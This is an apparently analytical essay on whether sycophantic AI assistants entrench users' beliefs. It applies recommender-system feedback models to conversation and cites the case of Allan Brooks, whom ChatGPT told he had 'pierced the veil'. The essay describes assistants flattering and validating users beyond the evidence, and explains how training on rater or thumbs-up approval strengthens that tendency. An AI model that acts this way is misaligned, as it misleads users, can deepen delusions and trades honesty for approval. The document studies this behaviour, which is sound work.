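# Sycophantic agreement as a feedback loop: does an assistant that agrees with its users entrench their beliefs?

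## The claim that repeated agreement amplifies what a user believes

AI assistants such as ChatGPT often agree with the people who use them, sometimes when they should not. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. One worry is that it creates a feedback loop in which a person suggests an idea, the assistant endorses it, and the person comes back with a stronger version, which the assistant also endorses.

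In one example from May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, was asking ChatGPT about pi when he remarked that using mathematics to describe nature seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world". According to Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, ChatGPT replied, "That's an incredibly insightful way to put it". Brooks then made the bolder suggestion that all numbers might change over time and acquire new properties. When he added that traditional geometry only measures still frames in a moving picture, ChatGPT told him that he had "pierced the veil" and was ahead of advanced thinkers in physics and philosophy. This was only 36 messages after his first question about pi, and for most of the next three weeks he believed he had made a historic discovery.

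Brooks might have arrived at the bolder theory even without the praise, and no transcript can show what he would have written next if the reply had been lukewarm.

### Sycophancy and its source in training

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter a user because of what the user has said, beyond what the facts support. Telling someone who thinks the Earth is round that they are right is not sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, meaning validation where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) counts only agreement with a false position, whether the user states it or implies it in the phrasing of a question. This stricter definition is easier to measure, but it leaves out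 much of what people bring to an assistant, such as whether a boss is unfair or a tax is too high. These questions have no settled answer, and an assistant that sides with whoever is asking could reinforce either opinion.

The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, a program that scores answers so that the preferred ones tend to score higher, and then adjust the assistant to produce high-scoring answers more often without straying too far from where it started. If the raters lean even slightly towards answers that side with the user, the reward model picks up that lean along with everything else. Shapira and colleagues work out when this increases sycophancy. Take a prompt in which the user is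 wrong, and let p be the share of the original model's answers that agree with the error. Under light training, p changes by roughly

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting),

where β is the strength of the training pressure. Agreement therefore grows if agreeing answers score better, on average, than corrections do. It also grows most where the original model's answers were evenly split: for the same gap in reward, an error that the model endorsed half the time shifts about 25 times as much as one it endorsed once in a hundred answers. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe the underlying trouble as proxy failure, since a rater's approval stands in for the user's long-term good and training pursues the approval. How far raters really do favour agreement is a matter of dispute, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues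 doubt that they favour it across the board.

### The comparison with recommender systems

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show a person, based on their characteristics and past behaviour. It forms a feedback loop with its user when its output affects the user and the user's response affects its later output. A slight preference for one category of item can then lead the system to fill a growing share of its recommendations with that category, while the user's liking for it also grows. In *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) call this preference amplification.

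*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the loop in a way that carries over fairly well to conversation. At each moment t, the user has an interest μₜ in each item, the system shows an item aₜ, and the user gives feedback cₜ, such as a click. The user's next interest may depend on all three. The system updates its model of the user, θₜ, based on what it showed and what the user clicked.

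| Part of the loop | In a recommender | In a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Item (aₜ) | The video, post or product on display | The assistant's reply, in particular the side it takes and how strongly |
| Click (cₜ) | The user opens or likes the item, or ignores it | The user's next message, which accepts, extends or disputes the reply |
| Preference (μₜ) | The user's interest in that kind of item | The user's position on the question |
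| System's update (θₜ to θₜ₊₁) | A revised estimate of what the user will click | A longer conversation, plus any stored memory of the user, from which the assistant generates its next reply |

The last row is the least obvious. The assistant's underlying network does not change during a conversation, but the text it works from does, and that is enough to change its next reply. Memory carries the update from one conversation to another. Milton notes that a few weeks before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI had given ChatGPT the ability to draw on details from a user's earlier chats.

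Social media feeds and chatbots both respond to what their users do. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Enders et al., 2026) draws a sharper difference than the table suggests, and understates how responsive feeds are, by calling a person's relationship with a feed largely one-way and the relationship with a chatbot two-way. Still, a recommender has to infer the user's taste from clicks and choose from existing items, whereas an assistant reads the user's opinion in plain words and can write a reply to fit it. The reply can express the opinion as strongly as the user did, which is mirroring, or more strongly, which is overshoot, as in the remark about piercing the veil.

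The comparison also brings in a questionable assumption from Bhagat and colleagues, that users drift slightly towards recommended items that suit them and away from those that do not. That is plausible for cookery videos, but a belief about vaccines or geometry also depends on evidence, and the user may have plenty of evidence that did not come from the assistant. Jiang and colleagues use "filter bubble" for the system's narrow selection of content and "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on the user's interest. In those terms, an assistant that agreed with every word could put its user in a complete filter bubble without producing an echo chamber.

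### Extremity, confidence and entrenchment

"Amplifies what a user believes" can mean several things. Suppose a woman rates her support for banning cars from her city centre at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 is neutral, and spends an evening discussing the ban with an agreeable assistant.

Afterwards she may still answer 6 but feel 90 per cent sure of it, up from 50 per cent, in which case her confidence has risen but her position hasn't changed. She may instead answer 8, which counts as extremization because her view has moved further in the direction she already leaned. Or she may still answer 6, no surer than before, but show entrenchment, meaning that her belief has become more resistant to contrary evidence. For example, a solid study of lost trade that would have brought her down to 4 last week now leaves her at 6.

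Psychologists make similar distinctions. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) reviews work in which a strong attitude is by definition stable and resistant to change. That work treats extremity as a predictor of strength, and when Conner and Norman extend the scheme to intentions, they list certainty as a predictor too. One would therefore expect extremity, certainty and resistance to change to be correlated, but measuring one does not measure the others. The questionnaire in *Values and attitude certainty* asked people for their attitude, then for their certainty on separate nine-point scales, and then for how well they had resisted an editorial. The last item measures only how resistant people think they were. Measuring entrenchment itself requires presenting people with contrary evidence and seeing how far their attitudes move.

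On a yes-or-no question of fact, position and confidence are the same thing, but entrenchment is still separate. Someone who goes from thinking a vaccine is 60 per cent likely to be dangerous to thinking it is 80 per cent likely has become both more extreme and more confident.

Some papers in this literature use "entrenchment" in senses that are not quite the same as resistance to evidence. *Martingale Score* (2025) defines belief entrenchment as a systematic tendency to update towards one's existing leaning whatever the evidence. Its test relies on a principle from probability theory, that a rational reasoner's expected belief after seeing new evidence equals the belief held before. Someone who is 60 per cent sure of something but expects to be 70 per cent sure after the next conversation should already be 70 per cent sure. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses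 the same term for the influence of a person's earlier messages on their later ones.

### Four steps that can fail separately

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the intuitive claim that constant agreement might turn "a kernel of suspicion into a staunchly-held belief". Four things have to be true for that to happen.

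1. The assistant's agreement follows the user's view.
2. Agreement moves the user.
3. The moved user draws stronger agreement.
4. The effects accumulate instead of levelling off.

For a feedback loop to form, the assistant's replies must depend on the opinion the user expresses. Researchers can test this by asking the same question with different opinions attached and comparing the replies. Chandra and colleagues imagine a user who is unsure about vaccines. If she opens by confessing doubts about the flu shot, a sycophantic assistant would tell her about a report of a severe allergic reaction. If she says instead that her parents think vaccines are dangerous but she is not so sure, it would cite a study that found no link to autism. This dependence on her opening matters more than the accuracy of the facts. An assistant that produced random falsehoods could mislead her badly, but Chandra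 and colleagues point out that her later messages would not reinforce its errors, so there would be no loop.

The claim is that an assistant's agreement makes users surer of what they already believe. This might happen because users take the assistant for an independent judge. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe the mistake as double counting, in which a person hears their own opinion repeated and treats it as new support. An assistant can also agree through the evidence it offers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers an assistant that selects examples to fit the user's stated hypothesis. The user grows surer with each example but gets no closer to the truth. Mehta and colleagues take seriously the rival account that the chatbot merely echoes someone who would have reached the same belief without it. Only a comparison with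 people who had no such conversation, or a different one, can distinguish the two accounts.

For a feedback loop to occur, the assistant must agree more strongly in response to a user whose belief has strengthened. Dohnány and colleagues argue that reinforced beliefs return to the chatbot as part of the text from which it generates further replies. An assistant that answers mild and fierce opinions alike with "great point" doesn't meet this condition, although its steady flattery might still strengthen users' beliefs. Mehta and colleagues distinguish four channels of influence, running from chatbot to person, from person to chatbot, from the person's earlier messages to their later ones, and from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. Through the last channel, an assistant's agreement could intensify during a conversation even if the user's belief stayed the same.

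**The effects accumulate.** Whether a small nudge becomes a spiral depends on how the effects of successive replies add up. If the first agreeable reply moves the woman in the car-ban example from 6 to 6.5, and each later reply moves her half as far as the one before, she goes to 6.75, then 6.875, and never passes 7. If every reply moves her half a point, she reaches 10 on the eighth. Mehta and colleagues explain that influence builds up when the effect of one message lasts until the next arrives, and dies away when it fades sooner. A person's original view, or what she hears from friends and newspapers, may also pull her back between conversations. This pull is called an anchor, and much of the mathematics depends on its strength.

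### The slower loop through training

A second loop runs through training. Users rate replies or write messages, developers train the next model on that data, and the new model influences users again. This loop takes months, compared with minutes for the conversational loop, and it changes the model for everybody. OpenAI once added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that this weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

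Qiu and colleagues mainly study this slower process. They model one assistant and a group of users who learn from each other's stated beliefs, and show that the loop amplifies itself when the number of users, multiplied by the users' trust in the assistant and by the assistant's trust in the users, exceeds one. With a hundred users, this happens if each side gives the other's opinion more than a tenth of the weight the other claims for it. Past that threshold, the whole group becomes confident of something false. Qiu and colleagues concede that trust may shrink as the group grows. In their model the users' beliefs converge, which is nearly the opposite of one person moving further in the direction they already leaned. The main subject here is the conversational loop, and training matters to it chiefly because it determines how agreeable an assistant is when the conversation begins.

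### What would count as evidence

The most direct test would randomly assign people to an agreeable assistant, a neutral one, or a control group that answers the same questions without discussing them with a chatbot. If the claim is right, people who talk to the agreeable assistant should end up further in their original direction than the others. The gap should widen as the exchanges go on, and the agreeable assistant's replies should become more emphatic as its users do. People who began on opposite sides should also polarize, or move further apart.

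Several results would count against the claim. Users might shift no more than the control group, however much the assistant flattered them. They might shift after the first reply and then stop, in which case agreement persuades but its effect does not keep growing. Or users on opposing sides might move towards the middle. A null result from a single short exchange would be weaker evidence, because the effect would need time to accumulate.

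An experiment with a chatbot instructed to agree can show that agreement is capable of affecting people's beliefs, but not that an ordinary chatbot, used as released, agrees often or strongly enough to do the same. If participants become more confident in their opinions but their positions stay the same, the experiment supports the claim that agreement increases confidence. It doesn't show that agreement makes opinions more extreme.

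## Recommender models in which preferences grow more extreme

Jiang and colleagues describe a loop between a user and a recommender but leave open how an item changes the user and how the user's reaction changes the next item. Depending on these two rules, a preference can grow without limit, grow ever more slowly, or stop after a modest shift. Four papers choose different rules, but none uses data on real people to estimate how items change users. Their theorems therefore show what follows from an assumption about users, and that assumption still needs evidence.

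### Interest that feeds on itself

Jiang and colleagues begin with one item that the system serves over and over. The user's interest in it is a number μ, positive for liking and negative for dislike, with no upper or lower limit. At each step it changes by a random amount, and the odds of a rise or a fall may depend on its current level. Interest "degenerates" if it travels arbitrarily far from where it began, which can happen in a weak or a strong sense:

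- weak degeneracy: lim sup |μₜ − μ₀| = ∞
- strong degeneracy: lim |μₜ − μ₀| = ∞

Under weak degeneracy, a user's interest eventually passes every limit, but it may keep returning to its starting point in between. Under strong degeneracy, it moves away and does not return. Both statements hold with probability one.

Theorem 1 gives very mild conditions for the weak kind. There must be some threshold such that interest at or above it always has a chance of rising, and interest at or below it always has a chance of falling. A continuity condition keeps those chances from approaching zero within any bounded range. The proof considers a range from −B to B. From any point in that range, interest has at least some small probability ε of moving outward by ε or more, so a run of outward steps long enough to leave the range also has a positive probability. With unlimited attempts, interest is therefore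 certain to leave the range.

The result is weaker than the word "degenerate" suggests. A number that goes up or down by one on the toss of a fair coin satisfies the conditions, though nobody would call that a feedback loop. So does a number that, once well away from zero, moves back towards it 99 times in 100. It spends nearly all its time close to zero, but on very rare excursions it passes any given limit.

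Theorem 2 captures self-reinforcement by adding two conditions. No single step can exceed a fixed size, and once interest is strong enough in either direction, the average step must be outward by more than a fixed amount. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity. An interest that strays far enough has a better than even chance of never returning, and if it does return, it will stray again until one departure is permanent. The second condition is demanding because the outward push must not fade. Someone who already adores an item must still, on average, gain more than that fixed amount of interest from seeing it again.

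A simpler version without randomness makes the dividing line visible. Suppose that

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b,

where k is the strength with which current interest feeds its own change and b is a constant nudge. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially unless it starts exactly at the balance point −b/k. With b = 0 and k = 0.1, an interest of 1 becomes 2.6 after ten servings and 117 after fifty. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k however often the item appears. Below −2 it overshoots the balance point by more each time and swings ever wider.

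The recommender comes into play in the simulations. There are 100 items, and the system serves five of them at each of 5,000 steps. The user clicks on an item with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ), which is 50 per cent for an interest of 0 and 73 per cent for an interest of 1. A click raises interest in that item by an amount δ, and a failure to click lowers it by δ. Since an item the user likes gets more clicks than refusals, liking tends to build: at μ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the average gain is 0.0046 per showing. Jiang and colleagues compared five algorithms, which drove interest away from its starting point in this order, fastest first:

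1. Optimal Oracle has access to every item's δ and serves the five largest.
2. Oracle has access to the user's true interests and serves the five highest.
3. Thompson sampling draws a plausible click rate for each item from the record of past clicks and serves the top five.
4. UCB, short for upper confidence bound, ranks items by past click rate plus a bonus for those it has seldom tried.
5. Random picks five items blindly.

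All the recommenders except Random soon narrowed their output to about five items. Random still degenerates, even though it ignores the user completely, because in this model the tendency to extremes comes from the user. The recommender controls only how often each item is shown, and the push per showing is the same under Random as under Oracle. Random shows any given item at one step in 20, or about 250 times in the whole run, whereas Oracle can show its top five at all 5,000 steps.

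Only items with positive δ meet the conditions of Theorem 2, so Jiang and colleagues are not quite right that it implies interest in every item diverges here. They draw δ from the range −0.01 to 0.01. An item with a negative δ loses appeal when the user clicks on it and gains appeal when the user doesn't, which pulls interest back towards zero.

Making the recommender less accurate does not reliably slow degeneration. A little noise in Oracle's ranking sped it up by introducing items with a larger δ from outside the original top five, and only heavier noise slowed it down. A growing supply of new items worked better, because no item then has to appear more than a limited number of times. When the pool grew with the square root of time, interest stopped degenerating under Random and nearly stopped under UCB. Under Thompson sampling it stopped only when the pool grew in proportion to time,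 and under the two oracles it continued at every growth rate tested.

Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, changed the simulated user instead. They kept the click rule but drew δ from 0 to 0.01, so that every item reinforces itself. Random fluctuation in the user's interests did not stop the loop, because the fluctuations cancel out and the reinforcement remains. The loop did stop when the user occasionally lost interest and started afresh. If such a reset happens with probability q at each step, interest climbs between resets by an average of no more than the mean step times (1/q − 1). With a mean step of 0.005 and one reset per hundred steps, that limit is about 0.5. People do get bored, change jobs and find other hobbies, so a model without resets probably overstates a recommender's effect.

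### A user who always exceeds the prediction

In the theorems of Jiang and colleagues, items are unrelated to one another and the system has no particular method of choosing them. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object to both simplifications. Their recommender uses matrix factorization, a standard technique that describes each item by a short list of features x and each user by a matching list of weights u. For a film, a feature might be its length or its share of car chases, and the weight is how much the user likes that feature. The item's score, s = u·x, is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight, and the system predicts that the user will like the item with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s).

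The system doesn't always show the item with the highest score. It picks at random with probabilities that rise with the score, using a formula called softmax:

probability of showing item x = e^(b × score of x) / (sum of e^(b × score) over all items).

The number b sets how strongly the system favours items with high scores. If two items score 1 and 0, the higher-scoring one appears 62 per cent of the time when b is 0.5 and 88 per cent when b is 2. After each reaction, the system adjusts u to reduce its prediction error.

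The user's rule is the unusual part. The true probability that the user likes an item is the system's prediction plus a drift:

true probability = σ(s) + g × (room left) × r(s), with r(z) = K z exp(−z²).

Here g, between 0 and 1, is how impressionable the user is, and K ≈ 2.33 is a constant that keeps r between −1 and 1. The room left is 1 − σ(s) for a positive score and σ(s) for a negative one. Drift has the same sign as the score. Suppose g is 0.5 and an item scores 0.7. The system predicts a 67 per cent chance of a like, but the true chance is 83 per cent. Likes are therefore more frequent than predicted, and the system raises its estimate. By definition, the true chance then rises above the new estimate too.

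Kalimeris and colleagues ask whether these updates can reach a fixed point, a value of u that the system has no reason to change. As long as the items vary in every feature, there is exactly one, at u = 0, where every score is zero and the system predicts a probability of one half for every item. This fixed point is unstable. The expected update to u adds, for each item, a positive multiple of (u·x)x. An item with a positive score moves u towards itself, and an item with a negative score moves u away. In both cases the squared length of u rises by at least a positive multiple of (u·x)², so u grows longer at every step from any starting point except zero. If the features are also uncorrelated, a further lemma shows that every non-zero score keeps its sign and moves away from zero, so extremization occurs item by item.

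Simulations with 100,000 artificial items, and with real film and song ratings as starting points, matched the theorem. Predicted liking moved towards 100 per cent for items with positive scores and towards zero for the rest. Even when only one item in a thousand was of a certain type, a user who initially leaned towards that type saw more and more of it, through ordinary items that resembled it.

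This growth can be slow. The drift function r(z) peaks at a score of about 0.7, then falls rapidly because of the factor exp(−z²). Kalimeris and colleagues justify this by saying that people with a firm opinion are unlikely to change it much. The gap between true and predicted liking is about 0.17 at a score of 0.7, but only about 0.00002 at a score of 3. In the simplest case, the system shows a single item at every step, with g = 0.5 and a learning rate of 1. A score that starts at 0.7 then reaches about 2.6 after a thousand steps and only about 3.7 after a million, which raises the chance of a like from 67 per cent to 93 and then to 98. If the learning rate shrinks over time, the score could level off, since the lemma guarantees only that u keeps getting longer. Kalimeris and colleagues leave the speed of divergence as an open question.

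A more basic objection to the assumption behind this result is that the user in the model also has no taste apart from the system's estimate of it. If the system mistakenly gave a positive score to something the user found dull, the definition would make the user like it, and by more than predicted. It is therefore unsurprising that the model has no stable fixed point, because the user's rule makes any prediction other than indifference too weak.

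Kalimeris and colleagues also report a field experiment on a Facebook video recommender. The users in it had seen a lot of borderline nudity, which is mild and breaks no Facebook rule. On average over a week, more than 25 per cent of the videos they saw were classified as borderline nudity by an automated classifier. For about 37,000 of these users, the recommender multiplied the score of borderline videos by 0.1, and a control group of the same size kept the ordinary ranking. Over three weeks the first group saw progressively fewer of these videos, and its overall interaction with content, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2 per cent.

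The experiment provides useful evidence about demotion but hardly tests preference amplification. It measured what people saw and how much they interacted, and a video whose score falls by 90% will appear less often whether or not a loop exists. The rise in interaction also fits the theory poorly. If a steady supply of borderline videos had taught users to like them, taking the videos away should have reduced the number of likes. Perhaps many of these users had never much wanted the videos.

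### Preferences that move to meet the item

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give the user a preference that exists independently of the system's estimate. They picture it as an arrow p of length one, pointing in some direction in a space of features, and each item as another such arrow q. The user's affinity for an item is the cosine of the angle between the two: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposed. The user follows a rule called biased assimilation, moving towards content that already appeals and away from content that doesn't:

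new p = p + η × (affinity) × q, rescaled to length one,

where η is the step size. The simplest recommender for this user shows the same item for ever. If initial affinity is positive, p converges to q, and if it is negative, p converges to the exact opposite of q.

Take an initial affinity of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, and a step size of 0.1. The first showing adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of the item to the user's arrow, whose component along q becomes 0.55. The arrow is now slightly too long, at 1.026, and rescaling leaves an affinity of 0.536. Writing a for affinity, Dean and Morgenstern's proof gives the whole path:

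1/aₜ² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) × (1/a₀² − 1).

Their proposition gives the exponent as −t, but the single step above confirms the −2t in the proof. With a₀ = 0.5, the last bracket is 3. After 10 showings, the right-hand side is 3 × 1.1^(−20) = 0.446, so affinity is about 0.83. After 20 showings, affinity is about 0.97, and the angle has shrunk from 60 degrees to 14.

The user's preferences move quickly because the item pulls harder the more the user likes it. The movement is limited because rescaling keeps the arrow's length fixed, and its direction stops changing when it matches the item's. Whether the user becomes more extreme therefore depends on where the item is. A user with extreme views and some affinity for a moderate columnist would end up moderate if shown only that columnist.

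A recommender can therefore earn high ratings with very little information about the user. If it keeps showing any single item for which the user has positive initial affinity, the user's preferences shift to match that item, and the total shortfall from perfect ratings stays below a fixed limit however long the recommender runs. High satisfaction at the end is not evidence that the recommender identified what the user wanted at the start. When a platform has fewer items than users, users whose preferences are near the same item also become alike, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

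They then look for a policy that leaves preferences roughly where they were, and find that a random mixture of items that pull in different directions works. Always showing the item closest to the user's initial preference fails unless that item is a perfect match, because the user's preference drifts to the item and stays there. Suppose instead that two items lie 30 degrees to either side of the user's preference and the system shows each half the time. The sideways pulls cancel and the pulls toward the middle reinforce each other, so the preference stays near its starting point. In general, p converges to the dominant eigenvector of the average of qqᵀ, which is the direction along which the items are most strongly aligned. The designer chooses the probabilities so that this direction matches the user's initial preference.

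Dean and Morgenstern's method requires a rich enough set of items. If the two items lay 60 degrees to either side of the user's preference, the strongest common direction would be at right angles to that preference, and the mixture would push the user away from it. The method also requires steps that shrink over time, as if people became less impressionable with experience, because with a constant step each new item keeps moving the preference and it never settles. Finally, it needs the user's initial preference. The system can in principle infer this from reactions to a varied enough set of items, even though showing them changes the preference, but Dean and Morgenstern leave a practical method for noisy reactions to later work.

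### Opinions that stay tied to their starting point

All three user rules so far lack an anchor. Nothing in them draws people back to what they thought before they opened the app. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, put one in. Their user has an opinion o between −1 and 1 on a single issue, such as immigration, and reads a news aggregator whose articles are all either fully against (−1) or fully in favour (+1). After each article the opinion becomes a weighted average:

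oₜ₊₁ = α o₀ + β oₜ + γ × (position of the article), with α + β + γ = 1.

The weight α applies to the user's original opinion o₀, β to the current opinion o and γ to the article. The user clicks with probability ½ + ½ × o × (position of the article), so a user with an opinion of 0.2 clicks on 60 per cent of favourable articles and 40 per cent of hostile ones. The recommender keeps a tally for each side and, with probability 1 − ε, shows an article from the side with the higher share of clicks. With probability ε it shows one from the other side. This scheme is known as epsilon-greedy, and Rossi and colleagues mostly set ε at 0.05.

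Suppose first that every article is favourable. The opinion comes to rest at the value o* that the update leaves unchanged, so o* = α o₀ + β o* + γ. Moving the o* terms to one side gives (1 − β)o* = α o₀ + γ, and since 1 − β equals α + γ,

o* = (α o₀ + γ) / (α + γ).

For o₀ = 0.2, α = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 (which makes β 0.7), the resting value is 0.14/0.3, or 0.47, more than twice as extreme as the user's initial opinion. Each article closes 30 per cent of the remaining distance, so the opinion is at 0.28 after one article, 0.42 after five and 0.46 after ten. Further articles of the same kind hold it near 0.47. With occasional hostile articles (ε = 0.05), the resting value is 0.43.

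An even mixture of the two kinds would leave the same user's opinion at 0.13 on average, slightly milder than at the start. The recommender's choice of side therefore accounts for a difference of 0.3. It also raises the click rate to about 70 per cent, from 50 per cent with the even mixture. Rossi and colleagues show that raising ε reduces both the distortion of opinions and the click rate. The trade-off between the two depends only on the user.

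The model can also move people to the opposite side of neutral. The aggregator opens with one article from each side in random order, and about one time in six our user will click on the hostile one and ignore the favourable one. The system then shows mainly hostile articles, which lower the user's opinion and make hostile articles more attractive. If that continues, the user ends at about −0.17. With these weights, the feedback loop amplifies whichever side gets an early lead for anyone who starts between −0.45 and 0.45. People with stronger views get articles that agree with them, so the loop reliably amplifies their existing opinions. Even so, in most of the simulations people finished with a more extreme opinion than they had at the start.

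The articles themselves are largely responsible for that. Since every one of them sits at an end of the scale, an article on the user's own side is always at least as extreme as the user. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, let articles take any position. Under constant exposure the opinion settles at a weighted average of the starting view and the article, with the same weights as before, here two thirds and one third. An article at 0.4 therefore takes the user from 0.2 only as far as 0.27. (What happens when the recommender is an assistant that takes its position from the user is a matter for the next section.)

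Lanzetti and colleagues also warn that surveys taken before and after can show no effect even when nearly everyone has changed their mind. This happens if recommendations are distributed in the same way as people's initial opinions and anchors are very weak. Each person then ends up near whatever article the system happened to give them, while the distribution of opinions across the population looks unchanged.

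An anchored shift is also reversible. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model users who can decline to open an article and whose opinions move back towards their starting values when they do. A user who always clicks ends up with a mixture of their starting opinion and the recommendation. A user who gradually stops clicking returns to their original opinion, and one who clicks less only after drifting too far can stay within a chosen distance of it. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh attribute the return to influences outside the platform, which they assume to be strong.

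The same recommender rules can polarize one population and depolarize another. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated 500 anchored users who received videos through a softmax recommender. When initial opinions clustered around neutral and the recommender strongly favoured whatever each user had engaged with, the average squared opinion rose by about 69 per cent and the spread of opinions by 34 per cent. When the population began in two opposed camps, both measures fell. People near the ends of the scale have little room to become more extreme, and most of the available videos are less extreme than they are.

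### What separates growth from a bounded shift

The models differ most in what happens to a preference that is already strong.

| Model | Effect of another item on a strong preference | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Pushes it outward by at least a fixed average amount | Grows without limit |
| Kalimeris and colleagues | Pushes it outward by an amount that fades to almost nothing | No stable resting point, but growth slows to a crawl |
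| Dean and Morgenstern, one fixed item | Turns it towards the item, at constant length | Stops at the item or its opposite |
| Rossi and colleagues | Competes with a pull homeward that strengthens with distance | Stops between the starting opinion and the articles |

Preferences stop growing more extreme in these models if some restoring force grows at least as fast as the reinforcement. The bounded scale does not explain why the last model stops short of the extreme, because if α is zero, Rossi's user goes all the way to 1 when every article is favourable. Jiang and colleagues also point out that their theorems carry over to a bounded scale, where degeneration means heading for one of the ends.

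Adding an anchor to Jiang's linear rule makes this exact. Leave out the constant nudge, and let interest gain k times its current value at each step while an anchor of strength a draws it back towards μ₀:

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + kμₜ + a(μ₀ − μₜ).

If a is larger than k, interest settles at aμ₀/(a − k). Otherwise it grows without limit. With k = 0.05, interest doubles if the anchor a is 0.10 and grows sixfold if it is 0.06. A bounded shift can therefore still be large, and when a is close to k, two people who differ slightly in how firmly they hold their original view could have very different outcomes.

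Of these assumptions, the anchored rule is better supported. It is a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model from sociology, which Davidson and Ye note is one of the few models of opinion change with extensive empirical support. However, that support comes from studies of people influencing one another, so it provides little evidence about how firm the anchor is when the influence comes from software.

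The long-run result also does not determine how much preferences change early on. In Jiang's simulation, interest can grow without limit, but ten clicks in a row on the same item raise it by at most 0.1, enough to raise the chance of a click from 50 to 52.5 per cent. In Rossi's model, ten favourable articles move the user from 0.20 to 0.46, nearly as far as that user will ever go.

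## What those models predict when an assistant mirrors an opinion

An assistant writes its reply to fit the user's message, so it can take any position, including exactly the user's own. None of the recommender papers covers a system like that. The next three subsections apply the papers' equations to an agreeable assistant, and the results do not appear in the papers.

### When the reply matches the user exactly

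In the anchored model of Rossi and colleagues, a user's new opinion is a weighted average of the original opinion, the current one and whatever the system shows. If the system is an assistant that returns the user's current opinion, all three are equal at the first exchange. Since the weights add up to one, the new opinion is the same as the original, and this repeats at every later exchange. A user who starts at 0.2 on the scale from −1 to 1 is still at 0.2 after a thousand such replies.

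With the weights used earlier (α = 0.2, β = 0.7, γ = 0.1), an assistant that always took the neutral position would bring the same user down to 0.13. In a trial comparing the two assistants, the flattered users would end up more extreme, and experimenters could easily blame the flattery even though those users hadn't moved at all. The trial would need a no-chat control to show which group had changed.

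Mirroring does slightly slow an opinion's return to its original value after something else has disturbed it. Suppose an argument with a friend has pushed the user from 0.2 to 0.5. If the assistant keeps repeating the user's current view, the anchor removes a fifth of the excess at each exchange, and after five exchanges the opinion is at about 0.30. If the assistant held to the user's original 0.2 instead, the opinion would be at 0.25.

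In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a reply that points the same way as the user's arrow never changes the arrow's direction. They note that always recommending the user's initial preference would perfectly meet both of their goals, which are to please the user and to leave the user's preferences alone. A recommender may have no item that matches that preference exactly, but an assistant can write a reply that does, so an assistant that always agrees is ideal by this model's standard. That standard is reasonable for taste in films but poor for beliefs about vaccines, where leaving a false belief in place is not a success.

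The other two models predict the opposite. In the model of Kalimeris and colleagues, a reply that exactly matches the user's tastes strengthens those tastes without changing their direction. In the earlier example of a single item with an initial score of 0.7, the first ten exchanges raise the predicted chance of a like from 67 to 82 per cent, more than half the rise that a thousand exchanges would bring. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, a click on an item with a positive δ also increases the user's interest, and the gains do not shrink as interest grows.

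The models' predictions differ because they represent the user's response differently. In Rossi's model and in Dean and Morgenstern's, the user moves towards an item they like and stops on reaching it. In the other two models, each liked item works more like a reward and strengthens the user's preference even if it contains nothing new.

### When the assistant goes further than the user

Let k now stand for the assistant's overshoot, so that it answers an opinion o with the position k × o. Mirroring is k = 1. A reply that agrees but hedges has a k between 0 and 1, and a reply that contradicts the user has a negative k. As long as k × o stays on the scale, the anchored rule becomes

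oₜ₊₁ = α o₀ + (β + γk) oₜ.

The opinion comes to rest at the value o* that this update leaves unchanged, so o*(1 − β − γk) = α o₀. Since 1 − β equals α + γ,

o* = α o₀ / (α − γ(k − 1)).

This has the same form as the earlier result for an anchor competing with self-reinforcing interest. The reinforcement now has strength γ(k − 1), the weight the user gives the assistant multiplied by how far the assistant exceeds exact agreement.

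| Reply to a user who starts at 0.2 | k | Opinion settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the user with equal strength | −1 | 0.10 |
| Takes no side | 0 | 0.13 |
| Agrees at half strength | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Mirrors | 1 | 0.20 |
| Agrees at one and a half times the strength | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| Agrees at double strength | 2 | 0.40 |
| Agrees at triple strength | 3 | 0.47 |

An assistant that says "good point" and then adds qualifications belongs in the third row. It agrees with the user but makes their opinion slightly milder.

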